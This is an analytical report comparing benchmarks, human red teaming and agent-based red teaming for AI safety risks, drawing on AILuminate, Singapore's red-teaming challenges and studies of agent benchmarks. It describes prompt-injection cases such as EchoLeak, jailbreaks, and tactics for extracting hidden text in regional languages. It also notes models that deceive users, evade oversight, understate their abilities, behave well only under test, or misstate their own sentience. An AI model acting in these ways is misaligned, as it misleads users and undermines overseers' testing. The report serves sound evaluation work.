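# Choosing between benchmarks, human red teaming and agent-based red teaming for different AI risks

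## The four kinds of test and the five kinds of risk

Safety testing an AI system means giving it inputs and judging whether its responses or actions could cause harm. Developers test their models before release and publish results in documents called system cards. Government institutes, outside firms and businesses that build products on a model also run their own tests. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether to release a model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare. The tests fall roughly into four kinds: static benchmarks, customisable benchmarks, manual red teaming and agent-based red teaming.

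All four kinds of test have a target and a judge. The target is the model or application under test. The judge decides whether a response counts as a failure, and may be a person, a simple rule (such as checking for a certain phrase) or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. Judges often match that standard poorly.

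The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. Suppose a tester tries ten wordings of each of 100 forbidden requests, and one wording works for 50 of the requests while none works for the rest. The ASR is 50% by goal and 5% by attempt. A reader therefore needs to know the attempt budget, which is the number of tries and the amount of time or money the tester had for each goal. The reader also needs the threat model, which states who attacks, with what aims, access and resources, and what counts as success. A system can hold up well against a teenager with a free account but badly against an intelligence service with a stolen copy of the model.

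### Who chooses the next test

The four kinds of test differ in who chooses the next test case, whether that choice depends on the target's earlier answers, and whether the result is a failure rate or a list of failures.

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run the same way on every system. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces the format to machine learning, where researchers held back part of a dataset and reused it to keep scores comparable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a class sitting an exam. The benchmark's designers choose every item before the system answers any of them, and others can reproduce the resulting score.

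With a customisable benchmark, the evaluator first adapts the items, scenarios or scoring to one system or use, then freezes the suite and runs it like any other. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The purpose of adapting a benchmark is to make the test more realistic. For a customer-facing application, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends prompts, interaction styles and tasks close to real use in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). However, companies' scores are harder to compare when each has adapted the benchmark differently.

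In manual red teaming, people search for failures and adjust their approach based on what they see. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds no coherent theory behind the practice, but does find a common aim of covering a system's whole "harm surface". Manual red teaming naturally produces a list of failures, with transcripts showing how each came about. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teamers traditionally collected such qualitative information and now increasingly report attack success rates (ASRs) as well.

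In agent-based red teaming, an AI agent plans, runs and revises tests towards a stated goal. This is easy to confuse with a scripted attack, which is also automated but follows a fixed procedure. For example, the pipeline in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a curated set of prompts, generates and mutates variants of them, and sends these to the target under a fixed query budget. A procedure of this type can even keep the variants that work and discard the rest, but it can vary only what its designers specified in advance. Unlike a script, an agent can abandon its whole approach, read the application's help pages and make a different plan. The boundary is blurry, since a script with enough branches starts to resemble an agent.

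Scripts also overlap with benchmarks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful behaviours, as a benchmark with a stated threat model and a reproducible scoring pipeline, but also as closely tied to automated attacks. A "HarmBench result" may therefore come from giving the target the plain requests or from using a script that reworks them against it, and the two results can differ greatly.

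| Tool | Who chooses the next test | Does the choice depend on earlier answers? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | The benchmark's authors, before the run | No | A rate, comparable across systems |
| Customisable benchmark | The evaluator, before the run | No, once the suite is frozen | A rate for one system or use |
| Manual red teaming | A person, during the test | Yes | A list of failures, sometimes a rate |
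| Agent-based red teaming | An AI agent, during the test | Yes | Both, if the agent runs many times |
| Scripted attack (for contrast) | A fixed procedure | Only in ways its designers laid down | A rate, and the inputs that worked |

Not everyone uses these terms as this report does. CSET warns that "red-teaming" has picked up several meanings, and *Singapore proposes new global standard for AI benchmarking, red teaming* (Semilla, 2026) reports an April 2026 proposal for an international standard on both methods. Some evaluators use several methods on the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a NIST pilot that put seven applications from five organisations through model testing, red teaming and field testing.

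### What can go wrong

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, build up across a society, and no test of a single system will measure them. It helps to divide the other two categories further, because the choice of test depends on what a failure looks like and who can recognise it. The five kinds of risk used here overlap with the policy areas in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) but do not match them one for one.

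The most familiar risk is harmful content, meaning text or images that the system should refuse to produce, such as material for a scam or sexual images of a real person. The failure usually appears in a single response that a judge can examine.

Other harms depend on language, culture or the length of a conversation. A judge from another country may not recognize an insult, and a chatbot may gradually come to endorse a user's delusion without producing any one sentence that looks alarming by itself. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes testers trying to get protected information out of an application. They needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but a single simple question worked at once in Khmer. One case proves little about Khmer in general, but it shows how misleading an English-only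 test could be.

The third kind, hijacking and data leakage, concerns AI agents, which read email, call other software and act for their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, to make it act against its user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has since patched it. Because the failure is an action, a judge who reads only the agent's final reply can miss it. Leaks also happen without an attacker, and Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart have tested whether agents can finish routine workflows without leaking data.

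The worry with biological, chemical and cyber misuse is that a model might help someone do serious damage that they could not otherwise do. A correct answer to a hard virology question is only indirect evidence that it could. An uplift study provides more direct evidence by comparing how well people do a task with and without the AI system. Even then, as CSET points out, evaluators measure proxies for the risk, since nobody carries out the attack.

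Misconduct by the model itself doesn't require an attacker. A model may deceive its users, evade oversight or understate its own abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. This evaluation awareness can make a test of any risk unreliable, but it is a bigger problem in tests for misconduct, because behaving well only during the test is a form of the misconduct the tester is looking for.

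### How often, and whether at all

A test that shows whether a system can fail may provide almost no information about how often it fails, and vice versa. For example, a single failure that the tester can reproduce proves that the system can fail, but is little evidence of how often it does. Results with no failures are harder to interpret, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines what they are worth as evidence.

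If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs of some type, the chance of a clean run, meaning no failures in *n* independent inputs, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur takes *n* = 520, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of a clean run is only 0.5%. At one in 1,000 it is 59.4%, and at one in 10,000 it is 94.9%. A clean run of 520 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such inputs is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is good enough if the failure is only a nuisance, but a system that handles a million such requests a month could still fail up to about 5,700 times a month. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a tester would need 29,956 prompts to keep the chance of a clean run below 5%.

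A clean run barely helps show whether the system can fail at all, because a system that fails very rarely and one that never fails will both usually produce a clean run. In Kaur's formulation, if a testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system has the fault by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. A clean run with any number of prompts barely changes those odds if the failure is rare enough.

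A skilled search can do better than this. According to Kaur, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the search succeeds against an unsafe target than against an acceptable one. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take roughly 4,400 passive prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. For this calculation to hold, Kaur says, a whole adaptive campaign must count as one trial, even if it includes a hundred probes, because each probe depends on the one before. Someone must also have measured the campaign's success against a model known to have the fault, which laboratories almost never report. The paper is a preprint from a security company's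 research lab, its harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and simple, but none of this changes the basic point about clean results.

### One customer-service agent, four tests

An invented example, with made-up test results, shows the difference in practice. A phone company has an AI agent that chats with customers, reads their emails and looks up accounts. The agent should reveal account details only to the account's holder, after an identity check. To test whether the agent leaks these details, the company plants fake accounts with unique numbers. It can then easily judge each test by checking whether a planted number reached the wrong person.

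The company begins with a static benchmark of 520 stock requests for other people's private data, and the agent leaks nothing. By Kaur's arithmetic, the leak rate on requests like these is probably below 0.57%. The company can run the same items on a rival model that afternoon and compare the results. But the items predate the agent, so none of them tests its identity check or its inbox. A script that reworded each request twenty ways would test the agent more thoroughly on these requests, but it still wouldn't send any emails.

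Next, an evaluator spends two weeks on a customised suite of 600 scenarios in several languages, built around the company's own identity check. In 100 of them, an incoming email contains hidden instructions. The agent leaks in 12 scenarios, nine of which are email scenarios. The company now has a leak rate of 2% and a fairly good idea of where the agent is vulnerable, and it can rerun the suite after every repair. It still doesn't know what share of real conversations end in a leak, because the suite contains only scenarios the evaluator thought of, and the 2% depends on the mix. Adding another 100 email scenarios, for example, would raise the same agent's rate to 3%.

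Then six people attack the agent for two days. On the second afternoon, one of them finds that the agent stops asking for proof of identity late in a long conversation about a dead relative's account. Nobody had written a scenario like that. The company can fix the failure by the end of the week, but it cannot say how common it is, because the other five testers didn't try anything similar. If all six had found nothing, that would have counted as fewer than six independent trials, because the testers compared notes.

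Last, the company gives an AI agent a chat account, an email address, a limit of 200 messages and the goal of obtaining a planted number. It runs this attacker 50 times, each time from a fresh start, and eight runs succeed, a rate of 16% per campaign at this budget. Some of the eight transcripts combine chat and email in ways that neither the evaluator nor the six testers had tried. A limit of 400 messages might give a higher rate. The attacker doesn't mention a dead relative in any of the 50 runs. If all 50 had failed, the company could check whether the attacker was competent before trusting the result, by running it against a deliberately weakened copy of the target agent.

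### Where testers disagree

Bengio and colleagues contrast benchmarks and red teaming mainly by how well each can adapt. Benchmarks are standardised, but they vary in quality, no longer distinguish between models once most score near the top, and miss risks that arise in new uses. Red teams can tailor their tests to a particular system and look for its worst behaviour, but they may need special access and can overlook whole classes of risk. Finding nothing does not mean that the risk is low, especially when the team had little access or few resources. Results also depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Some researchers doubt that red teaming gives reproducible results.

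A customisable benchmark falls somewhere between the two sides of this contrast, because it adapts to the system but only before the run. The report's definition of red teaming also covers "a group of people or automated systems", and one of the main disputes is whether an AI agent can stand in for the people.

Supporters of benchmarks stress their repeatability and low cost. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but calls them particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. Supporters of human red teaming answer that people notice failures nobody has listed in advance. Supporters of agents think software can now do much of the searching for such failures, faster and in far greater volume. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* takes the milder position that adaptive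 attacks complement fixed benchmarks, whose coverage can lag behind new models and attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that, across all of these, ASR comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is better. If they are right, much of the numerical evidence for preferring one tool to another is weaker than it looks, and the case for each has to rest more on how rare the particular failure is, how bad it is, and who would recognize it.

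## The case for fixed and customisable benchmarks

Static benchmarks are a natural choice for valid comparisons because people design them to compare models. When every model answers the same items and the same judge scores the answers, a gap between two scores can't come from one tester having more skill or time than another. It can still come from chance, the judge's errors or a poor choice of items.

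### What identical items are worth

In 2024, outsiders could rarely compare the safety of leading models. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford looked for reported results on five safety benchmarks for 24 prominent models. They found none for 13 of the models, and no model had results on all five. They then ran all five benchmarks on every model and published the scores. An outside group can do this because a fixed benchmark needs little beyond access to the model, some computing time and an automatic judge.

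Identical items also suit regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose the phone company with the customer-service agent updates its model and reruns its 600 scenarios. The agent leaked in 12 before the update and now leaks in 20. If the company had written 600 fresh scenarios for the second run, it couldn't conclude much, since an unchanged agent would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Because it reused the same scenarios, it can see which results changed. Say ten scenarios that used to pass now fail, and two that used to fail now pass. If the update had made no difference, the twelve changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. The company gets stronger evidence from the same number of tests, and it can read the transcripts of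 the ten new failures.

A regression test can still mislead if it uses the wrong items. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a Llama model before and after further training on harmless tasks. After training on a set of school maths problems, the model gave fewer harmful responses than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks might have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the training made the model safer.

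### Building a benchmark

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a well-documented example of how to build such a test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the AILuminate family of benchmarks. The family now includes tests with images and with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals.

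Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) began designing *AILUMINATE* by dividing harmful content into 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified legal or medical advice. For each hazard, they state what a response may and may not contain. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. By contrast, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 66% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed don't explicitly specify their risks.

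MLCommons then hired three suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts. Half form a practice set for developers and half an official set for grading, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. The suppliers imitated two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who knows enough to add a simple pretext, but not an expert who studies each refusal and tries again.

The judge is an ensemble of language models, because people could not score thousands of responses per system quickly or consistently. MLCommons tuned it on responses that three human raters had each labelled, using the majority label. It also designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms. The designers had to keep the rules simple so that raters would label responses consistently. For example, medical advice with a disclaimer passes even if the advice is dangerously wrong.

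Next comes aggregation, or turning thousands of verdicts into a result. AILuminate first computes the percentage of responses that violate the standard:

S = 100 × (violating responses ÷ all responses)

It then divides S by the score of a reference system. As the reference score, MLCommons uses the worse score of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 up to 3 is Fair, and anything higher is Poor. Excellent has an absolute threshold of 0.1% violating responses.

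A relative grade can make a system seem safer than it is. On the results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the grade boundaries are 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating responses, which implies a reference score of about 15.4%. A system could therefore break the rules in more than a fifth of its responses and still be graded "Good", although the judge's false alarms probably inflate these percentages. The grade can also fall even if the system doesn't change, because the reference improves as better small models come out. Comparing systems across dates requires the raw percentages and the same version of the test.

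| | HELM Safety v1.0 (2024) | AILuminate Safety v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment, deception | 12 hazards |
| Items | Five existing public sets, from 100 to 58,492 items each | 24,000 new English prompts, half of them for grading |
| Judge | An answer key for multiple-choice questions, language models for the rest | An ensemble of language models, checked against human ratings |
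| Result | A score for each set, combined on a leaderboard | Percentage of violating responses, converted into five grades |
| Hidden items | None | The whole official set |

Averaging also causes problems when the tests measure different things. One of HELM Safety's five sets, XSTest, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model loses marks for refusing them. A model that refused nearly everything would do well on the harmful requests and badly on XSTest, and the average would hide both results. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the same problem in another leaderboard, aiXamine, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether a filter flags its output. Five widely used models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on aiXamine but refused fewer than 70% of newly generated unsafe prompts. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued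 195 safety benchmarks and found that metrics with the same label, such as "safety score", often use different judges, aggregation rules and threat models.

The last step is to hide some of the items. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers can't train on them, and it publishes only a tenth of the practice set. It can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set to look for signs that a model has learned the old ones. It keeps the exact make-up of the judge secret too, because a developer could otherwise use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score with a model that isn't perfectly safe. Developers who tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics risk exclusion.

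### The rule of three

Kaur's bound of 0.57% for a clean run of 520 prompts is an example of the rule of three. If a run of *n* items produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the failure rate at which a clean run has a 5% chance. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 items, the upper bound is about 1%.

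By this rule, a system with no violations on AILuminate's 1,000 prompts for one hazard could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the threshold for Excellent. If it had no violations on all 12,000 official prompts, the upper bound would be 0.025%.

These bounds hold only for requests drawn the same way as the items. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues say that using real prompts from unsuspecting users would be almost impossible, partly because of privacy. If real users ask for harmful things in ways the contractors didn't think of, the 0.025% doesn't apply to those requests.

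The items must also be independent. Suppose a designer reaches 300 items by writing ten variants of each of 30 prompts, and a model that refuses one variant always refuses the other nine. The designer has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%, not 1%. Ghosh and colleagues list this kind of padding among the ways a benchmark can fail. A weak judge also raises the bound. If it catches only half of all violations, 300 items with no detected violations give an upper bound of about 2%.

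### Adapting the test to the system

One objection to general benchmarks is that they test a general chatbot, while most businesses deploy something more specific. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and found that they range from convenient to customisable. NVIDIA's garak is at the convenient end. It comes with its own prompts, runs large numbers of tests at once and has a fixed threat model centred on prompt injection. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is at the customisable end, and CSET calls it an evaluation harness. (Developers also use "harness" for the software that gives an agent its tools and memory.) Inspect provides a common interface for testing many kinds of system, but the evaluator must supply the test data and write the code. CSET warns that even with a harness, teams without programmers may end up with whatever threat model the tool's makers built in.

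Project Moonshot, an open-source library, offers ready-made datasets, including safety and bias sets written for Singapore, alongside automated attacks. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools*, a guide from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, explains why a team might also write its own items. TruthfulQA, for example, tests factual accuracy with 817 questions across 38 categories, so only a few will be relevant to any one application. GovTech suggests borrowing a benchmark's method as well as its items. A team can define the risks of its own application, then have a language model draft questions for each.

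Local knowledge can also improve benchmark items. AILuminate's suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, working with social workers, psychologists and journalists.

Customised benchmarks make results harder to compare, since one bank's chatbot may fail more scenarios than another's only because the first bank wrote harder ones. A company that writes its own test can also unintentionally make it too easy, because it will tend to include the failures it has already thought about and fixed.

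A partial solution is to keep a common core and adapt the rest. AILuminate allows something like this by treating sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which an evaluator can leave out if they don't matter for its use. A publisher of adult fiction could drop the sexual content category and still compare its other hazard grades with other systems' grades, though not its overall grade. The phone company could run a public set unchanged and report its 600 scenarios separately.

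Whoever changes the items should also recheck the judge, because a judge that works on generic requests may misapply, for example, a phone company's rules on who can see an account. Over half of the tools in CSET's survey use AI systems as judges, and CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in the tools' documentation.

### Contamination, saturation and capability

Public test items tend to end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. GovTech's guide says this has probably happened to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of roughly 100,000 sentences that developers have often used for safety training. A model may then score well because it has seen the items before.

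It is difficult to say how much contamination inflates safety scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters that classify prompts as safe or harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on 1,300 prompts from public sets, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Part of that drop must come from harder items, because the new prompts disguised their purpose with context while the public ones were explicit. Chat models may also behave differently from filters.

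Defenders of benchmarks reply that evaluators can keep items private and replace them regularly. I think this is right, but each remedy has a drawback.

Testers usually have to send private prompts to the developer's servers to run them on a commercial model. Ghosh and colleagues list this as another way a benchmark can fail. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the items for mistakes. If testers replace items, they can't compare new results with earlier ones unless someone reruns the older models, which developers may have withdrawn. Neither secrecy nor replacement helps when a model recognises a test by its style and behaves better as a result.

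Saturation is the bunching of top scores that Bengio and colleagues complain of. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, not only safety ones, which found high or very high saturation in 29. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Saturation is a serious problem for anyone choosing between two leading models. It matters less for regression testing, because a test that every good model passes will still catch a model that has got much worse.

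A safety score may also rise because a model is more capable rather than safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present general capability gains as progress on safety.

For refusals, however, more capable models can score lower. In *SSP-Bench*'s tests of Google's Gemma 3 family, the safety score on new prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest. Weak models can also look safe by accident. In MLCommons' pilot tests combining images with text, some open models avoided harmful answers only because they had misunderstood the question. It therefore helps to report a model's capability next to its safety score.

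### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four benchmarks rank 12 models in roughly the same order, as they would if safety were a single quality. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a performance target and records how often it breaks ethical or legal constraints to do so. The team ran 50 items per model on AgentHarm, 50 on InjecAgent and up to 250 on AgentDojo, and took 78 to 80 scored runs per model from ODCV-Bench's published results.

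Some of the unsafe rates show how far the benchmarks diverged:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They found 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so there was no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

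Much of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks, because the benchmarks cover three different risks. There is no particular reason to expect a model that refuses harmful tasks to also resist hidden instructions in an email. The rankings are also based on little data. Ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on InjecAgent, so almost all of them tied. Those zeros are uncertain, since the study's 95% interval for no failures in 50 items runs up to 7%. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models scored between 4% and 20%, with overlapping intervals, so much of their order could be chance.

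The contrast between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, because both are meant to test prompt injection. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as a real vulnerability, and point out that the models ranked similarly in four of its five simulated workplaces. But a scoring error that affected all the workplaces would produce the same consistency, so the result needs an independent rerun. If the rerun confirms it, a buyer who saw only one of the two scores would seriously misjudge how vulnerable these models are to prompt injection.

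The study is good evidence against treating any one benchmark as a measure of safety in general, but it provides much less evidence about whether each benchmark measures its own risk well. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a common suite of eight to ten benchmarks that covers the risks, which would at least make it harder to choose a benchmark because it gives flattering results.

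### Plain requests for harmful content

The case for benchmarks is strongest when someone simply asks a model for something it should not provide. The whole failure appears in one response, so the judge doesn't need to follow a long conversation or inspect an agent's actions. Designers can define violations in advance. They can also write realistic test items fairly easily, because these users aren't trying to trick the model, and they can write enough items to measure fairly low failure rates.

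AILuminate's early results suggest that the method works for this purpose. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons included OLMo, an older open model with less safety training, as a control. It was the only one of 15 systems to be graded Poor, and a good grade would have cast doubt on the test. MLCommons also tested two Mistral models with and without a filter on their output, and both rose from Fair to Good with the filter. A company deciding whether to pay for such a filter can use this comparison more directly than a red team's list of failures.

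Some benchmark responses need a specialist to judge them. MLCommons had Stanford psychiatrists label answers about suicide and self-harm, since they can spot unacceptable responses that an ordinary annotator may miss. Benchmark results are also weak evidence of how a system would respond to determined attackers. When MLCommons added a fixed set of jailbreaks to the prompts, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade, and Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapts to a particular model to get substantially more unsafe responses than the standard benchmark does.

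## The case for human red teamers

Benchmark designers have to know what a failure looks like before they can write an item to test for it. Human red teamers can start with a less definite idea, as the phone company's tester did with the dead relative's account. Supporters of manual red teaming add that people can judge whether a response is harmful in context, and that testers with the right background know things about a language, a profession or a stigma that benchmark designers don't.

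### Experts, crowds and public exercises

Human red teaming takes three main forms. The first is a small team of experts from inside or outside the developer. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked in healthcare systems.

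Other organisers recruit a crowd. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from language models, and described the results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists that paper among the sources for its method. Organisers can also recruit people with a particular experience. Kim and colleagues had 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul test chatbots for the common stereotype that people from those universities are inferior.

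Public exercises bring in outsiders on a larger scale. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three: NIST's online pilot in autumn 2024, an in-person event alongside the CAMLIS security conference that year, and the first Singapore challenge. Competitions with prize money can be far bigger. Gray Swan (2025), which organises them, counted 1.8 million attempts in one month.

### From brief to finding

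The first Singapore challenge is a good example of the procedure because IMDA published most of the details. IMDA ran it in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises such tests.

The organisers began by defining the risk, which was cultural bias in everyday use. They held two online workshops for experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The discussion started from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias written for the US. Participants brought examples in English and their own languages, then voted on the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. The Indian group put caste first, and five of the nine groups chose bias based on which part of the country a person comes from. BBQ has no category for either, so the experts had found gaps in a standard benchmark before the red teaming began.

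IMDA then told the testers to imitate ordinary users rather than attackers, gave them examples of acceptable and unacceptable prompts, and hid the models' names. Testers earned three points for getting a biased response with one prompt, two if it took two prompts and one if it took three, with bonuses for variety and for covering several kinds of bias.

Testers flagged any response they considered biased and wrote down why. Annotators, who had a written guide and half a day of training on borderline cases, then accepted or rejected each flag. At the in-person event, 54 testers flagged 2,209 responses and the annotators accepted 1,335, about 25 per tester. In the online round that followed, 308 people flagged 3,104 responses and the annotators accepted 1,887.

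In both rounds the annotators accepted about 60% of the flags. Such figures measure how often annotators agreed with testers, although IMDA calls them success rates. They leave out every response that nobody flagged, so they can't show how often the models produce biased answers.

### Language and culture

The testers worked on four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. At the in-person event, 86.1% of the accepted failures took a single prompt. The scoring encouraged short attempts, but the figure still shows that bias was easy to find without trickery. Questions that invited a flattering answer worked particularly well. For example, models would name a country's richest city when they might have refused to name its poorest.

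Some of the failures would be hard to spot without local knowledge. Thai testers gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom is often a compliment to someone's experience, but a judge who didn't know Thai would have seen only a fluent definition. Another tester, writing in English, asked for two short pitches to persuade the co-founders of a Tokyo company, a man and a woman, to adopt a dress code. The model emphasized reputation and competitiveness to the man, and morale and inclusion to the woman. Neither pitch is offensive by itself, so a judge has to compare them to see the stereotype.

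The annotators accepted 67.2% of flags in regional languages and 49.2% in English. IMDA takes this as a tentative sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. However, staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged the regional ones, so the gap could partly reflect differences in how strictly they judged.

The second challenge avoided this problem. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications in January 2026. A tester succeeded only by submitting the exact text, so nobody had to decide whether a response was harmful. Testers had three hours, divided equally between the English applications and versions of the same seven in one of 12 regional languages. The applications ran on two open 27-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3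 and a version of SEA-LION.

| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in the application's grasp of a language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the model splits text into units | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or cultural conventions | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Disguising the request as a different task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

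These rates are shares of all attempts, so they are more informative than the 2024 figures. They give only mixed support to the view that safeguards are weaker outside English. The applications leaked far more often in regional languages when testers exploited how text is split, and somewhat more often when they exploited gaps in language. Disguised requests worked about equally well in English and regional languages. Attacks based on cultural conventions worked better in English, even though local testers might seem to have the greatest advantage with them. The regional tasks were also translations of the English ones, so a tester who had solved one version had a head start on the other.

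The testers' observations are better evidence for using local people. Vietnamese testers solved the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but their approach didn't work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean testers found that colloquial Malay extracted the hidden text more easily than formal Malay translated from English. An evaluator who translated an English benchmark would probably miss such weaknesses. Many safety evaluations still concentrate on English, as an IMDA official complains in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, even though companies deploy the systems in Thai, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages.

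### Long conversations

Human red teamers can follow a conversation as it develops and change direction, so they can look for harms that build up over many messages. *Reality Check* (2025) considers red teaming especially valuable where harms may emerge gradually, such as in education and healthcare. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an attack took 6.7 turns on average and as many as 26. The 2024 Singapore challenge discouraged testers from using more than three prompts because IMDA wanted material for a single-prompt benchmark, so its results provide almost no evidence about long conversations.

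Psychological harm is probably the hardest case. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations that people had submitted after experiencing harm. All of these users had chatbots that professed romantic or strong platonic attachment and misrepresented their own sentience or abilities. The researchers warn that the sample isn't representative. It also can't show that these messages caused the harm, since people who came to no harm may have received similar ones. But the paper gives testers a list of behaviours to look for, which the researchers developed by reading these conversations.

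Turning that list into a test is difficult. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that the test conversations must be long and resemble those of vulnerable users, because datasets of general chatbot use don't cover the same topics and emotional dynamics. A healthy tester playing a deluded person may not behave like one, and recruiting people in crisis would put them at risk.

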